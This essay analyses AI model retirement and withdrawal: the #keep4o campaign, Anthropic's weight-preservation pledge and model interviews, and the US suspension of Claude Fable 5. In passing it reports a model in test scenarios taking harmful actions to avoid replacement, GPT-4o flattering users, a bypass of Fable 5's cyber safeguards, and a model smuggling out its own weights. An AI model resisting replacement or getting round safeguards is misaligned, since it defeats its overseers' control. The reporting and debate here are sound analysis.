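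A popular model can affect a company's income. Wu cites an estimate by the analytics firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's net revenue from mobile apps rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024. That increase reflects excitement about a new model, though. An old model is unlikely to attract many new customers, so its commercial value lies mostly in keeping subscribers who would leave without it.

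Users' threats to leave will restrain a purely profit-driven developer only if it expects to lose more from their departure than it would save by retiring the model. If 100,000 people use an old model, each pays $20 a month, and 30% would cancel, the developer would lose $600,000 a month in revenue. It would retire the model if doing so saved more than that. The net loss would be smaller, because the developer would no longer have to serve the people who left. The subscription price is real, but the other numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published what GPT-4o cost to run. The example shows why the threat of mass cancellation in February could fail even if many supporters meant it.

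Users also have trouble making a threat to leave believable. Each subscriber bears the full inconvenience of leaving but adds only $20 a month to the pressure, so subscribers are tempted to stay and hope that others will leave. People who depend on ChatGPT for other things may stay even after losing the model they prefer.

Commercial pressure is also unequal. Free users have no subscription to cancel, and they did not get GPT-4o back in August 2025. Large businesses have far more leverage than individuals. This influence depends on how much a customer spends, which makes it very different from the equal access that Pettit asks for.

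Pettit argues that the right to leave a state protects citizens from domination only if they can enter another state that would not dominate them. Switching to another company's hosted model does not meet that condition. The threat to leave could still make OpenAI more careful, even if leaving would not make the user independent.

A threat to leave amounts to control only when the developer cannot easily bear the loss. That could be the case when a small company depends on a few customers, or when a change is so unpopular that many subscribers would cancel. It was probably not the case with GPT-4o in February 2026. Cancellations that matter a great deal to a company short of cash may also matter very little after it raises billions of dollars, so users can lose their influence for reasons unrelated to them.

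### Evidence that could separate the explanations

In August 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini to paying users as well as GPT-4o, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. It later retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o, although neither had a campaign comparable to #keep4o. This suggests that the campaign had little effect on the retirement date. By contrast, o3 stayed in ChatGPT for months longer. OpenAI may have kept it because it was used more than GPT-4o, but if it was used less, the company's own priorities would be a better explanation.

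OpenAI's internal records would be more informative. If the company set a usage threshold before the January announcement and applied it to every model, that would support the view that it was responding to users in general. If it chose the date before looking up the usage figures, or retired GPT-4o while keeping less popular models that cost as much to run, that would suggest it was following its own wishes. Cost estimates would show whether other users stood to gain much from the retirement.

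OpenAI could also have easily studied the preferences of people who had stopped using GPT-4o. It could have offered the model to a random sample of users, including free users, and made it as easy to select as the newer models. It could then have asked them to choose between keeping it and, say, getting higher usage limits. The results would have measured what people wanted more accurately than OpenAI's usage figure did.

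A developer can follow its users' wishes closely for years without having to, so none of this would show that users had control. The best evidence of control would be a case in which a developer wanted to retire a model and had no sympathy for the people who objected, but kept it running because they could force it to. OpenAI's delay in withdrawing Codex after researchers protested in 2023 is not a clear example, since the company may have been persuaded rather than compelled. A better example would be a customer who held a reluctant developer to a contract.

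## Preserved weights, continued access and open release

A company that retires a model stops running it for users but does not have to delete the weights. Some of the campaigners who failed to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT now ask OpenAI to preserve or publish its weights. What users gain depends on whether the developer only stores the weights, a host still runs the model, or users have their own copy.

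| Situation | Can people use the model? | Who decides whether they can keep using it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer stores the weights | No, unless it starts running the model again | The developer |
| A host runs the model | Yes | The host, within the limits of any contract |
| Users have a copy of the weights | Yes, if they have the hardware or can find a host | The users |

Storing a model costs far less than running it. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fit on a one-terabyte hard drive, but running the model takes many expensive GPUs.

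### Anthropic's preservation pledge

On November 4, 2025, a week after retiring two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models with significant internal use. Anthropic called this a "small and low-cost first step." The Decoder reported that Anthropic repeated the pledge in Claude's constitution, a January 2026 document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have.

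Anthropic gives four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Anthropic also sees a safety risk in how models react to being replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 usually argued for its survival by ethical means, but it took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. "Most speculatively," Anthropic thinks models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

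The last two reasons are controversial. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, defends them partly by arguing that future models will learn from how companies treated earlier ones. He quotes Simon Willison, who dismisses concern for the models' welfare as "bizarre science fiction" but fully supports archiving their weights. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, takes the welfare concern seriously but rejects the safety argument. He argues that if a company has to design its policies to avoid provoking a model, it should not have released that model. Storage is so cheap that the benefits to users and researchers justify preserving weights in most cases, regardless of whether the welfare and safety arguments are right.

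### Interviews before retirement

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it, and to keep a record of its answers and any preferences about how the company develops and uses future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6 (a common name for the later version of Sonnet 3.5), the model's answers were generally neutral about its retirement and included a request for more help for users who had come to value a particular model.

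Anthropic's support page *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises users to try newer models as soon as the company announces a retirement, and to compare them on the conversations that matter most. Users can let the new model search their past chats, or ask it to read the ones they liked best and write instructions for itself. This may make switching a little easier for someone who misses a model's tone, though Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot fully reproduce the experience of a particular model.

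The interviews are weak evidence of what a model prefers, if it prefers anything. Critics whom Mowshowitz quotes think that Claude models are more guarded with Anthropic's staff, and they want outsiders to conduct some interviews. Mowshowitz agrees that outsiders should take part, but points out that a model also adapts to people who hope for an emotional answer. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), written on behalf of Anima Labs, a research group that opposes current retirement practices, reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained them to respond more calmly, which it has said is part of its approach.

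For users, the more important limitation is that Anthropic's commitments include a formal procedure for interviewing a model about its retirement, but none for interviewing the people who rely on it.

### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying subscribers can still use the model in the Claude app. It is also available through the API by request, and the company says it intends to "grant access liberally." Anthropic's website still described this access as current in October 2026.

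Opus 3's interview answers expressed an interest in sharing reflections outside conversations with users, so Anthropic also gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays and post them unedited, and say they would veto one only for a very strong reason.

Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many people inside and outside the company were fond of it and researchers found it interesting. It did not commit to doing the same for other models. It has since retired Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, apparently without announcing anything similar. Anthropic's list of retirements shows no continued access to these models, but it also omits the arrangement for Opus 3, so this is weak evidence. The company says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point."

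Other models might have qualified if popularity had been the test. In their essay *On Deprecations*, Tessera and Janus (2025), the founders of Anima Labs, cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. They report that the later version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 was getting more use there than many newer models when Anthropic retired it. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of Anthropic's, but the example suggests that heavy use isn't enough to keep a model available.

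Subscribers who prefer Opus 3 have so far not had to switch to another model. But like GPT-4o's subscribers after August 2025, they have the model only for as long as the company chooses. Anthropic has not said how long access will last. It promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but Opus 3 has already been retired, so it is unclear whether subscribers would be entitled to any warning before losing access.

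### What storage makes possible

A developer that keeps a retired model's weights can bring the model back later, including for reasons nobody foresaw, such as a scientific dispute about how it behaved. Deleting the weights makes retirement permanent, because training a new model on the same data would not produce exactly the same weights.

Once a developer deletes a model's weights, users can't influence whether the model returns, even if the developer becomes sympathetic to them. Storing the weights allows a willing developer to bring the model back, but users still have no influence if the developer is unwilling, so storage alone gives them no control.

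A host also needs software that loads the weights and turns text into the numbers the model processes. That software can stop working when chips or security requirements change, so a developer that wanted to be able to make the model available again would have to preserve the software along with the weights and test them together from time to time.

Some losses would remain even if the model came back unchanged. Tessera and Janus argue that storage does not preserve the relationships and habits people formed around a model, because people find other tools or drift apart while it is gone. This argument is strongest for people who want a companion and weakest for researchers, who may be happy to run an experiment five years later. Tessera and Janus add that being able to restore a model is not the same as restoring it. A company that never does so leaves its users where deletion would have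 left them.

Haggstrom thinks developers should sometimes not keep a model's weights. He imagines a company discovering, after releasing a model, that the model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Someone could steal the stored weights, or an AI system could smuggle them out, so keeping them might be reckless. Anthropic's November 2025 statement lists no exception for such a case, and Haggstrom concludes that the company should not have made the commitment. A reader of his essay suggested keeping the weights for a limited time in a secure facility with no internet connection, so that researchers could find out what went wrong.

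The objection justifies adding a narrow exception to the pledge but not abandoning it, since few retired models are likely to be that dangerous. However, if the developer alone decides when the exception applies, it regains some of the discretion it gave up by making the pledge. An outside body could confirm the danger before the developer deleted anything.

### Pledges from other developers

Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's commitments went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs. OpenAI's public list of retiring models contains no promise to keep their weights, and 量子位 reported in October 2026 that the company had not answered the campaign's request for such a promise.

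OpenAI may well be keeping the weights anyway. They are cheap to store and useful for comparison with newer models, and the company may need them as evidence in the lawsuits over GPT-4o. A public promise to keep them would still help users, because they could plan around it and criticize OpenAI if the company broke it.

Such a promise matters less for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models, because both companies have published the weights and other people have copies. This does not help users of Google's main Gemini models, which Google hosts and has not published.

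### If the developer fails or is sold

Anthropic's pledge lasts at least for "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company," so it is least certain if the company is sold or closes, which is when users might need it most. If another company bought Anthropic and kept it as a subsidiary, the pledge would presumably continue, but the new owner could change the policy. If the buyer absorbed Anthropic completely, Anthropic would no longer exist as a company, and the buyer could argue that it had not inherited the pledge.

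If a developer went bankrupt, its model weights would probably be among its most valuable property, so the administrators would have a reason to sell them rather than delete them. But the buyer might want only the newest models. Old models that bring in no revenue would be the easiest to lose, perhaps by accident when someone closed a storage account.

Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could promise to arrange for someone else to take over the weights if the company ceased to exist before they were safe to publish. A reliable arrangement would need a named successor and money set aside beforehand, because a company in financial trouble has many creditors and is unlikely to give priority to people who miss an old chatbot.

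### Paying to keep a model running

Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for hardware reserved for them. OpenAI says developers can arrange this "in some cases", but it directs them to its sales team and does not publish a price, a minimum order or a maximum period.

Dedicated capacity addresses the main economic objection to keeping little-used models, because the customer pays for the chips even when they are idle. An extra year of access could be very valuable to a company that has fine-tuned a model or is still testing a replacement.

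A group of individuals might also be able to afford it. If a model needed ten GPUs and each cost $3 an hour to rent, running them around the clock would cost about $21,900 a month, which 1,100 people could cover by paying $20 each. These numbers are invented, and they leave out engineers' time and the extra machines needed at busy hours, but the cost would not obviously be out of reach for a community the size of GPT-4o's. It would be harder to get OpenAI to agree to sell access to such a group.

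Tessera and Janus ask why Anthropic does not allow something similar through Amazon, which already rents dedicated capacity to customers who pay in advance. They argue that Anthropic would have little upkeep to do. Amazon would still have to maintain the software, and during a chip shortage either company might prefer to use the hardware for newer models, so the true cost could be higher than the rental price.

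A customer who waits until a retirement announcement to buy capacity is also in a weak position, because only the developer can supply the model or permit someone else to, and the developer knows the customer has a deadline. The customer would do better to negotiate an option at the start, such as the right to rent the model for up to two years after shutdown at an agreed price. That would limit the developer's discretion, but only toward that customer. OpenAI's current offer delays the switch for customers it accepts, but OpenAI can turn anyone down.

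### Access for researchers

Researchers often need much less than full public access. Someone checking a published result may need only a few thousand answers from the original model and may not mind waiting a week for them. A developer could load each old model for a few days every few months and run all the approved experiments together. The hardware costs would be low, although someone would still have to keep the old software working.

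Even occasional access would give researchers back most of what they lose when a model is retired, including the chance to ask it new questions. It would do almost nothing for a business that relies on the model to serve customers, or for someone who talks to a companion every evening.

Anthropic's request system for Opus 3 is closer to normal access, and it is open to anyone who would find the model valuable, not just researchers. But applicants need the company's approval, which is a particular problem for research that might embarrass the company, such as a study showing that an old model was less safe than it had claimed. The company could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria and letting an independent committee hear appeals. Researchers would then have some control over access, although the company could still end the program unless it had agreed not to.

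### Custody by a third party

A developer could also give a copy of the weights to an independent organization. Tessera and Janus propose a nonprofit foundation for this purpose. They report that representatives of Anima Labs and another group, Upward Spiral, have publicly offered to help set one up. The foundation would keep the weights secret to protect the developer's technology, and could run old models for the relatively few people who want them.

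Businesses already use a similar arrangement, called escrow, for ordinary software. A supplier deposits its source code with a neutral custodian, which gives the code to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. With an AI model, the agreement could instead require the custodian to offer access once the developer has retired the model everywhere.

Placing a copy of a model with a custodian limits the developer's discretion only if the contract sets conditions for access that the developer cannot change alone. A custodian that only stores a backup protects the model against accidents and the developer's bankruptcy, but users cannot reach it. If the developer can take the copy back or veto access, it keeps its discretion. A contract with such conditions would also make it easier for users to leave the developer, because they could move to the custodian and keep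 the same model.

The custodian could also verify that the model is genuine. When releasing a model, the developer could publish a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file of weights. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash. Years later, researchers could then check that the custodian was running the exact model named in a published study.

Custody also creates problems. Every additional copy gives thieves another target, which strengthens Haggstrom's objection for dangerous models. The foundation would need money for decades. Users might also end up subject to the custodian's discretion instead of the developer's, since the custodian too could decide that a model was no longer worth running. By Pettit's standard, users would need some control over the custodian, for example through seats on its board and a guaranteed notice period.

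### Releasing the weights at retirement

Open release would give users the most independence, because nobody could withdraw the model once people had copies. The latest proposal for GPT-4o, BlueBeba's October 2026 archiving plan, asks OpenAI to publish the weights under a suitable license but keep its data and methods private. According to 量子位, BlueBeba compares this to asking for the finished dish without the recipe, and points out that OpenAI would no longer have to serve the model itself. He also accuses the company of treating GPT-4o as too valuable to release even though it considers the model too outdated to keep running.

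The license would affect who benefits from an open release. The opensource4o coalition asked for Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The February 2026 petition asked only for noncommercial research use. Most GPT-4o users would need a company to host the model for them, which a noncommercial license might forbid. The narrower request is easier for OpenAI to grant, but it would help researchers much more than people who want to resume their conversations.

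If the weights were released under a permissive license, several companies could offer the model and compete on price and reliability. Users could switch hosts much more easily because they would keep the same model. But a new host would have to imitate ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, which also shaped how GPT-4o behaved. A business would not automatically get its fine-tuned version, but it could train one again from the published weights.

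### The case against release

Releasing a model's weights would disclose its size and design, because people can run a model only if they know how its parts fit together. Competitors could also study the weights directly. The comparison with a finished dish therefore understates what a release would reveal. Mowshowitz considers it unreasonable to ask Anthropic to give up trade secrets in this way, and quotes the researcher Janus, who also accepts that companies may act in their own interest here.

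This partly answers BlueBeba's accusation. A model can be too expensive to serve to a few users and still contain ideas that the company uses in its current products. But those ideas presumably lose value as competitors discover them too, so trade secrets are a better reason to delay release by a few years than to refuse it permanently.

Misuse is another concern, because anyone with the weights can train a model further to remove its refusals, and the download doesn't include the developer's external safety filters. For an old model, the added danger depends on what people can already do with other open-weight models, some of which are now more capable than GPT-4o. Tessera and Janus make this argument about old Claude models, and add that serious cyberattacks rely on the newest systems. Their argument is persuasive for tasks where danger grows with ability, but it doesn't cover harm from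 how a model talks to people. Critics have accused GPT-4o, for example, of flattering vulnerable users.

Publishing a model's weights would protect users from its withdrawal, but the developer would also lose the power to correct every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It could withdraw the update within days because it ran every copy of the model. If a published model had a similar fault, OpenAI could issue a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

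Some people who care about the models themselves also oppose open release. Janus, quoted by Mowshowitz, asks whether people would want their own brains to be open source. Janus also reports that Opus 3's answers express worry about corrupted copies and a preference for trustworthy custodians, but treat open release as acceptable if there is no better choice. These answers are as sensitive to context as those in the retirement interviews. Some users might still share the worry, because a stranger could retrain the model they think of as a companion to be abusive.

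Anthropic seems unlikely to publish its old models soon. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed an open letter on open weights. OpenAI had signed, but that did not lead it to release GPT-4o.

A developer that publishes one old model does so at its own discretion, and users of its other models have no assurance that theirs will follow. The developer could give them that assurance by committing at launch to publish a model's weights two years after retirement, unless an independent reviewer found a serious danger. It might then postpone retirement to keep its technology private, which would suit the people who rely on the model. It might also keep the model nominally available at a price nobody would pay, so the promise would have to count that as retirement.

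## Withdrawal for safety reasons and by government order

Users have good reason to want harmful models withdrawn quickly. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and giving three months' notice first would have helped very few people. But someone has to decide that a model is dangerous, and users may have no way to challenge that decision.

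### The safety case against GPT-4o

Users' approval helped cause the problem with the April update. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. People who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it. Many users complained once it was public, but someone who enjoyed the praise might not have noticed anything wrong.

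OpenAI was also concerned about "unhealthy" emotional reliance, and Wu notes that the company said GPT-5 had reduced it. But OpenAI decides what counts as unhealthy, and many of GPT-4o's supporters would disagree with its judgment.

The most serious allegations come from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had made their son dependent on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility, telling the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use, which required a parent's consent. In November 2025, plaintiffs in California filed seven more lawsuits with similar claims about GPT-4o, four over suicides and three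 over delusions or other psychological harm. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it trained ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support.

If accurate, the families' accounts show how badly a long conversation can go, but not how often this happens or whether another model would have responded better.

Keeman and Keeman compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 mini. In their scripted conversation with a 17-year-old who had self-harmed, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 out of 10 for recognizing the crisis in the second and third exchanges, and missed it in two of the five runs. GPT-5 mini's average never fell below 7.8. In another conversation, a lonely retiree gradually came to depend on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth exchange, while GPT-5 mini's stayed close to 10.

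But GPT-5 mini sometimes gave riskier advice. In a conversation about panic attacks, its advice scored 7.64 for safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. Because there were few runs and the automated scores were unchecked, these results are a reason for concern but don't prove that GPT-4o was more dangerous overall.

OpenAI's January 2026 retirement notice cited low usage and improved successors rather than any of these harms. Safety may still have influenced the decision, since the lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason not to call its own product dangerous. However, OpenAI left the model in ChatGPT for another 15 days and kept versions of it in the API, which would be odd if it thought the danger was urgent. Safety concerns might have justified the retirement, but because OpenAI never gave them as a reason, users could not assess or dispute that justification.

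### The argument from manufactured attachment

Some critics think the qualities that made GPT-4o unsafe also produced the protests. VentureBeat describes a "loyalty loop" in which OpenAI trained GPT-4o on human ratings, which encouraged gratifying answers, and people then used the model more and became more likely to defend it. An OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that he hoped the model would die soon, and later apologized for the wording but not the reasoning. He thought GPT-4o tended to flatter users and reinforce delusions, and he saw the campaign to save it as evidence of the problem.

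On this view, OpenAI should give the protests less weight, much as a doctor should not keep prescribing an addictive drug just because patients ask for it. The argument works only if GPT-4o flattered its users, the flattery caused their attachment, and preferences caused by flattery deserve less weight.

There is good evidence that GPT-4o flattered people after an update in April 2025. But OpenAI withdrew that update more than three months before the first #keep4o protests, so the protesters were defending a different version. Critics thought that version was too agreeable as well, but the April episode alone is not enough to show that they were right.

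It is harder to show that flattery caused the attachment. In Wu's study, 34% of the posts that cited users' rights as a reason for keeping GPT-4o gave no other reason. Those objections could be valid even if the model flattered everyone. Of the posts that mentioned personalized help or a shared working history, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship. This suggests that some attachment grew out of useful work, although GPT-4o could also have flattered people while helping them.

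Keeman and Keeman suggest nearly the opposite cause. GPT-4o was reliably cautious about giving advice, such as by telling people to talk to their doctor, and users may have felt cared for as a result. GPT-4o was also the best of the three models at keeping appropriate boundaries as an AI when a scripted user tried to manipulate them through guilt. But Keeman and Keeman did not measure flattery or ask users why they liked the model, so their explanation is also unproven.

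Even if flattery did cause the attachment, that would not be enough reason to dismiss it. Companies design most products to please people, and few people would discount a reader's love of a novel because the author wanted readers to love it. A preference is more suspect if the person would give it up after learning how it arose. If someone rereads their old chats, notices that GPT-4o praised every idea, and still wants to talk to it, their preference is harder to dismiss.

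The argument could also be used to discredit any objection to a retirement. A developer could treat protest as evidence that the model has manipulated its users, and silence as evidence that nobody minds. Supporters of GPT-4o resented this kind of reasoning. In Wu's study, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to stigma, such as descriptions of users as addicted or delusional.

The argument also creates a problem for OpenAI, because the company chose how to train GPT-4o and earned money from its appeal. If that training made people dependent, OpenAI had more responsibility to help them stop gradually, as doctors often do by reducing the dose of an addictive drug over months. By that comparison, attachment created by training could justify retiring GPT-4o but would make 15 days' notice harder to defend.

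Experiments could help decide particular cases. Researchers with access to the weights could train a less flattering version of the model and let devoted users talk to both versions without knowing which was which. If users lost interest in the less flattering one, that would support the critics. Researchers could also show users flattering replies from their own chats and ask whether they still wanted the model.

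A developer could test whether the attachment was harmful by extending access for a random half of the people who asked for it, provided the model was not clearly dangerous, and then comparing the two groups' friendships, sleep and mental health over several months. If the people who lost access were better off, their protests would be a poor guide to their interests. The developer would have more reason to listen to them if they were still worse off months later.

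### Justified power and controlled power

A power is justified if there are good reasons for someone to have it, and controlled if the people subject to it can make the holder use it only for those reasons. Republicans want powerful institutions to meet both conditions. For example, a hospital may be justified in detaining a patient who is in immediate danger of suicide. Many countries still require doctors to record their reasons and let the patient challenge the detention before a judge or tribunal, which helps to control the hospital's power.

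OpenAI's power to withdraw the April 2025 update was justified, but users had little control over it. The company judged how serious the fault was and chose the remedy. It made a good decision and explained it publicly, but users could not have forced it to act if it had chosen to keep a version that people rated highly. Control can therefore mean being able to make a developer withdraw a dangerous model, as well as to stop it from withdrawing a safe one.

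Developers could give users more control without delaying urgent withdrawals, which the safety exceptions in their notice policies already allow. A developer could withdraw a model immediately, then publish its reasons within a week and let an independent reviewer examine the evidence, including any details that would help attackers if published. Users could submit evidence and appeal. If the reviewer found no serious danger, the developer would have to restore the model for the normal notice period.

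A developer might reasonably object to running a model it still believed was dangerous. A milder rule would let it keep the model offline but require it to compensate customers for the lack of notice. This would discourage developers from using safety as an excuse to save money, though it would do little for someone who wanted the model back. Publishing reasons would help even without a reviewer, because outsiders could criticize them, but users still could not overturn a bad decision.

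### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released on June 9. Users had almost none of these protections. The two models shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

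At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to bar all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that day. A customer claimed in a legal complaint, described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that the company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties.

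The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks called the problem serious and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, had revealed only minor, known software flaws, and enabled nothing that other public models could not do. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

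Outsiders could not easily judge who was right. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government had not published its reasons or even the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a weapon, it should expect a government to believe it.

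Anthropic accepted that the government's power to block unsafe models could be justified, but wanted it used through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." In republican terms, it complained that the power was not controlled.

### What customers lost and got back

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. The order directly affected Canadian members of its development team who worked from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential." According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it said was integral to its platform.

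The description "existential" is hard to believe, because the model had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Legion argued that it could not recover the competitive ground it lost during a suspension, but all Anthropic customers, including its American competitors, had lost Fable 5 at the same time. Still, a company can move its software to a new model in three days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the disruption could be especially serious for businesses whose systems automatically adopt the latest model. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating both models, so the order interrupted safety research.

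On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that 18 days passed between the order and its reversal. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that, in exchange, Anthropic made security commitments to look for and fix risks, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

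Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the restored model had a new filter, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5 would pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. This was more open than ChatGPT's routing of GPT-4o conversations in 2025, when users had to ask which model was answering. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the restored model was worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology.

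Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the case ended without settling whether the government had authority to issue the order.

### Depending on a government's discretion

The Commerce Department probably had more discretion over Fable 5 than the law clearly gave it. It used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license to export something. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis is plausible but notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

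Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. Users of a hosted model see its answers but never its weights or code, so it is doubtful that giving them access counts as exporting the model. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to foreigners from all countries.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the part of the department that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the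 government's experts may not have thought the flaw justified a complete ban, but their full assessment is not public.

The power can influence developers even when the government does not use it. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary system for companies to share new models with the government before release. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the Fable 5 order imposed the kind of mandatory approval that the executive order had ruled out. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. A company that cooperates because of this warning is in a similar position to Pettit's employee who can be fired at will. Its users depend on the government too, because the developer's promises cannot protect them from a lawful order to cut off access.

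A government and a developer have different things to justify when they withdraw a model.

| | Developer's routine retirement | Developer's safety withdrawal | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs justifying | The timing and the amount of notice | The danger and the lack of notice | The legal authority, the danger and the lack of a less restrictive option |
| Who is owed a justification | Customers, especially those it encouraged to rely on the model | Customers and anyone the model might harm | The company, its customers and the public |
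| How users can challenge it | Complaints, cancellations and limited contract claims | The same, though a safety exception may weaken their claims | Courts and, for citizens, elections and lobbying |

A government that orders a model withdrawn has more to justify than a developer that chooses to retire one, because it prevents a willing company from serving willing customers. When a developer retires a model, customers can still go to a competitor, but a government can impose the same restriction on every company in its territory. A government can also have better reasons to act, since a cyberattack using the model may harm people who never used it or agreed to its risks.

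Americans have more ways to control their government than to control Anthropic. They can vote, and members of Congress from both parties questioned Kessler in public. Legion could take the government to federal court, whereas its rights against Anthropic depended on its contract. But these checks are slow, and access had returned before the hearing or any court ruling. These checks also do much less for foreign users, whom the order targeted and who cannot vote in American elections.

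A bill introduced after the suspension shows how such a power might be more tightly controlled. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident. Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown and unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the secretary would have to explain it to Congress. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and, where feasible, notify users.

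The flaw in Fable 5's safeguards would probably not have met this standard, because nobody has reported that it caused damage on that scale. But the bill would not repeal the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used, so the government could still issue a similar order.

Under the bill, the company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered it. The bill gives users no right to appeal, so a customer in Legion's position would depend on the developer to fight the order, and the developer might prefer to negotiate.
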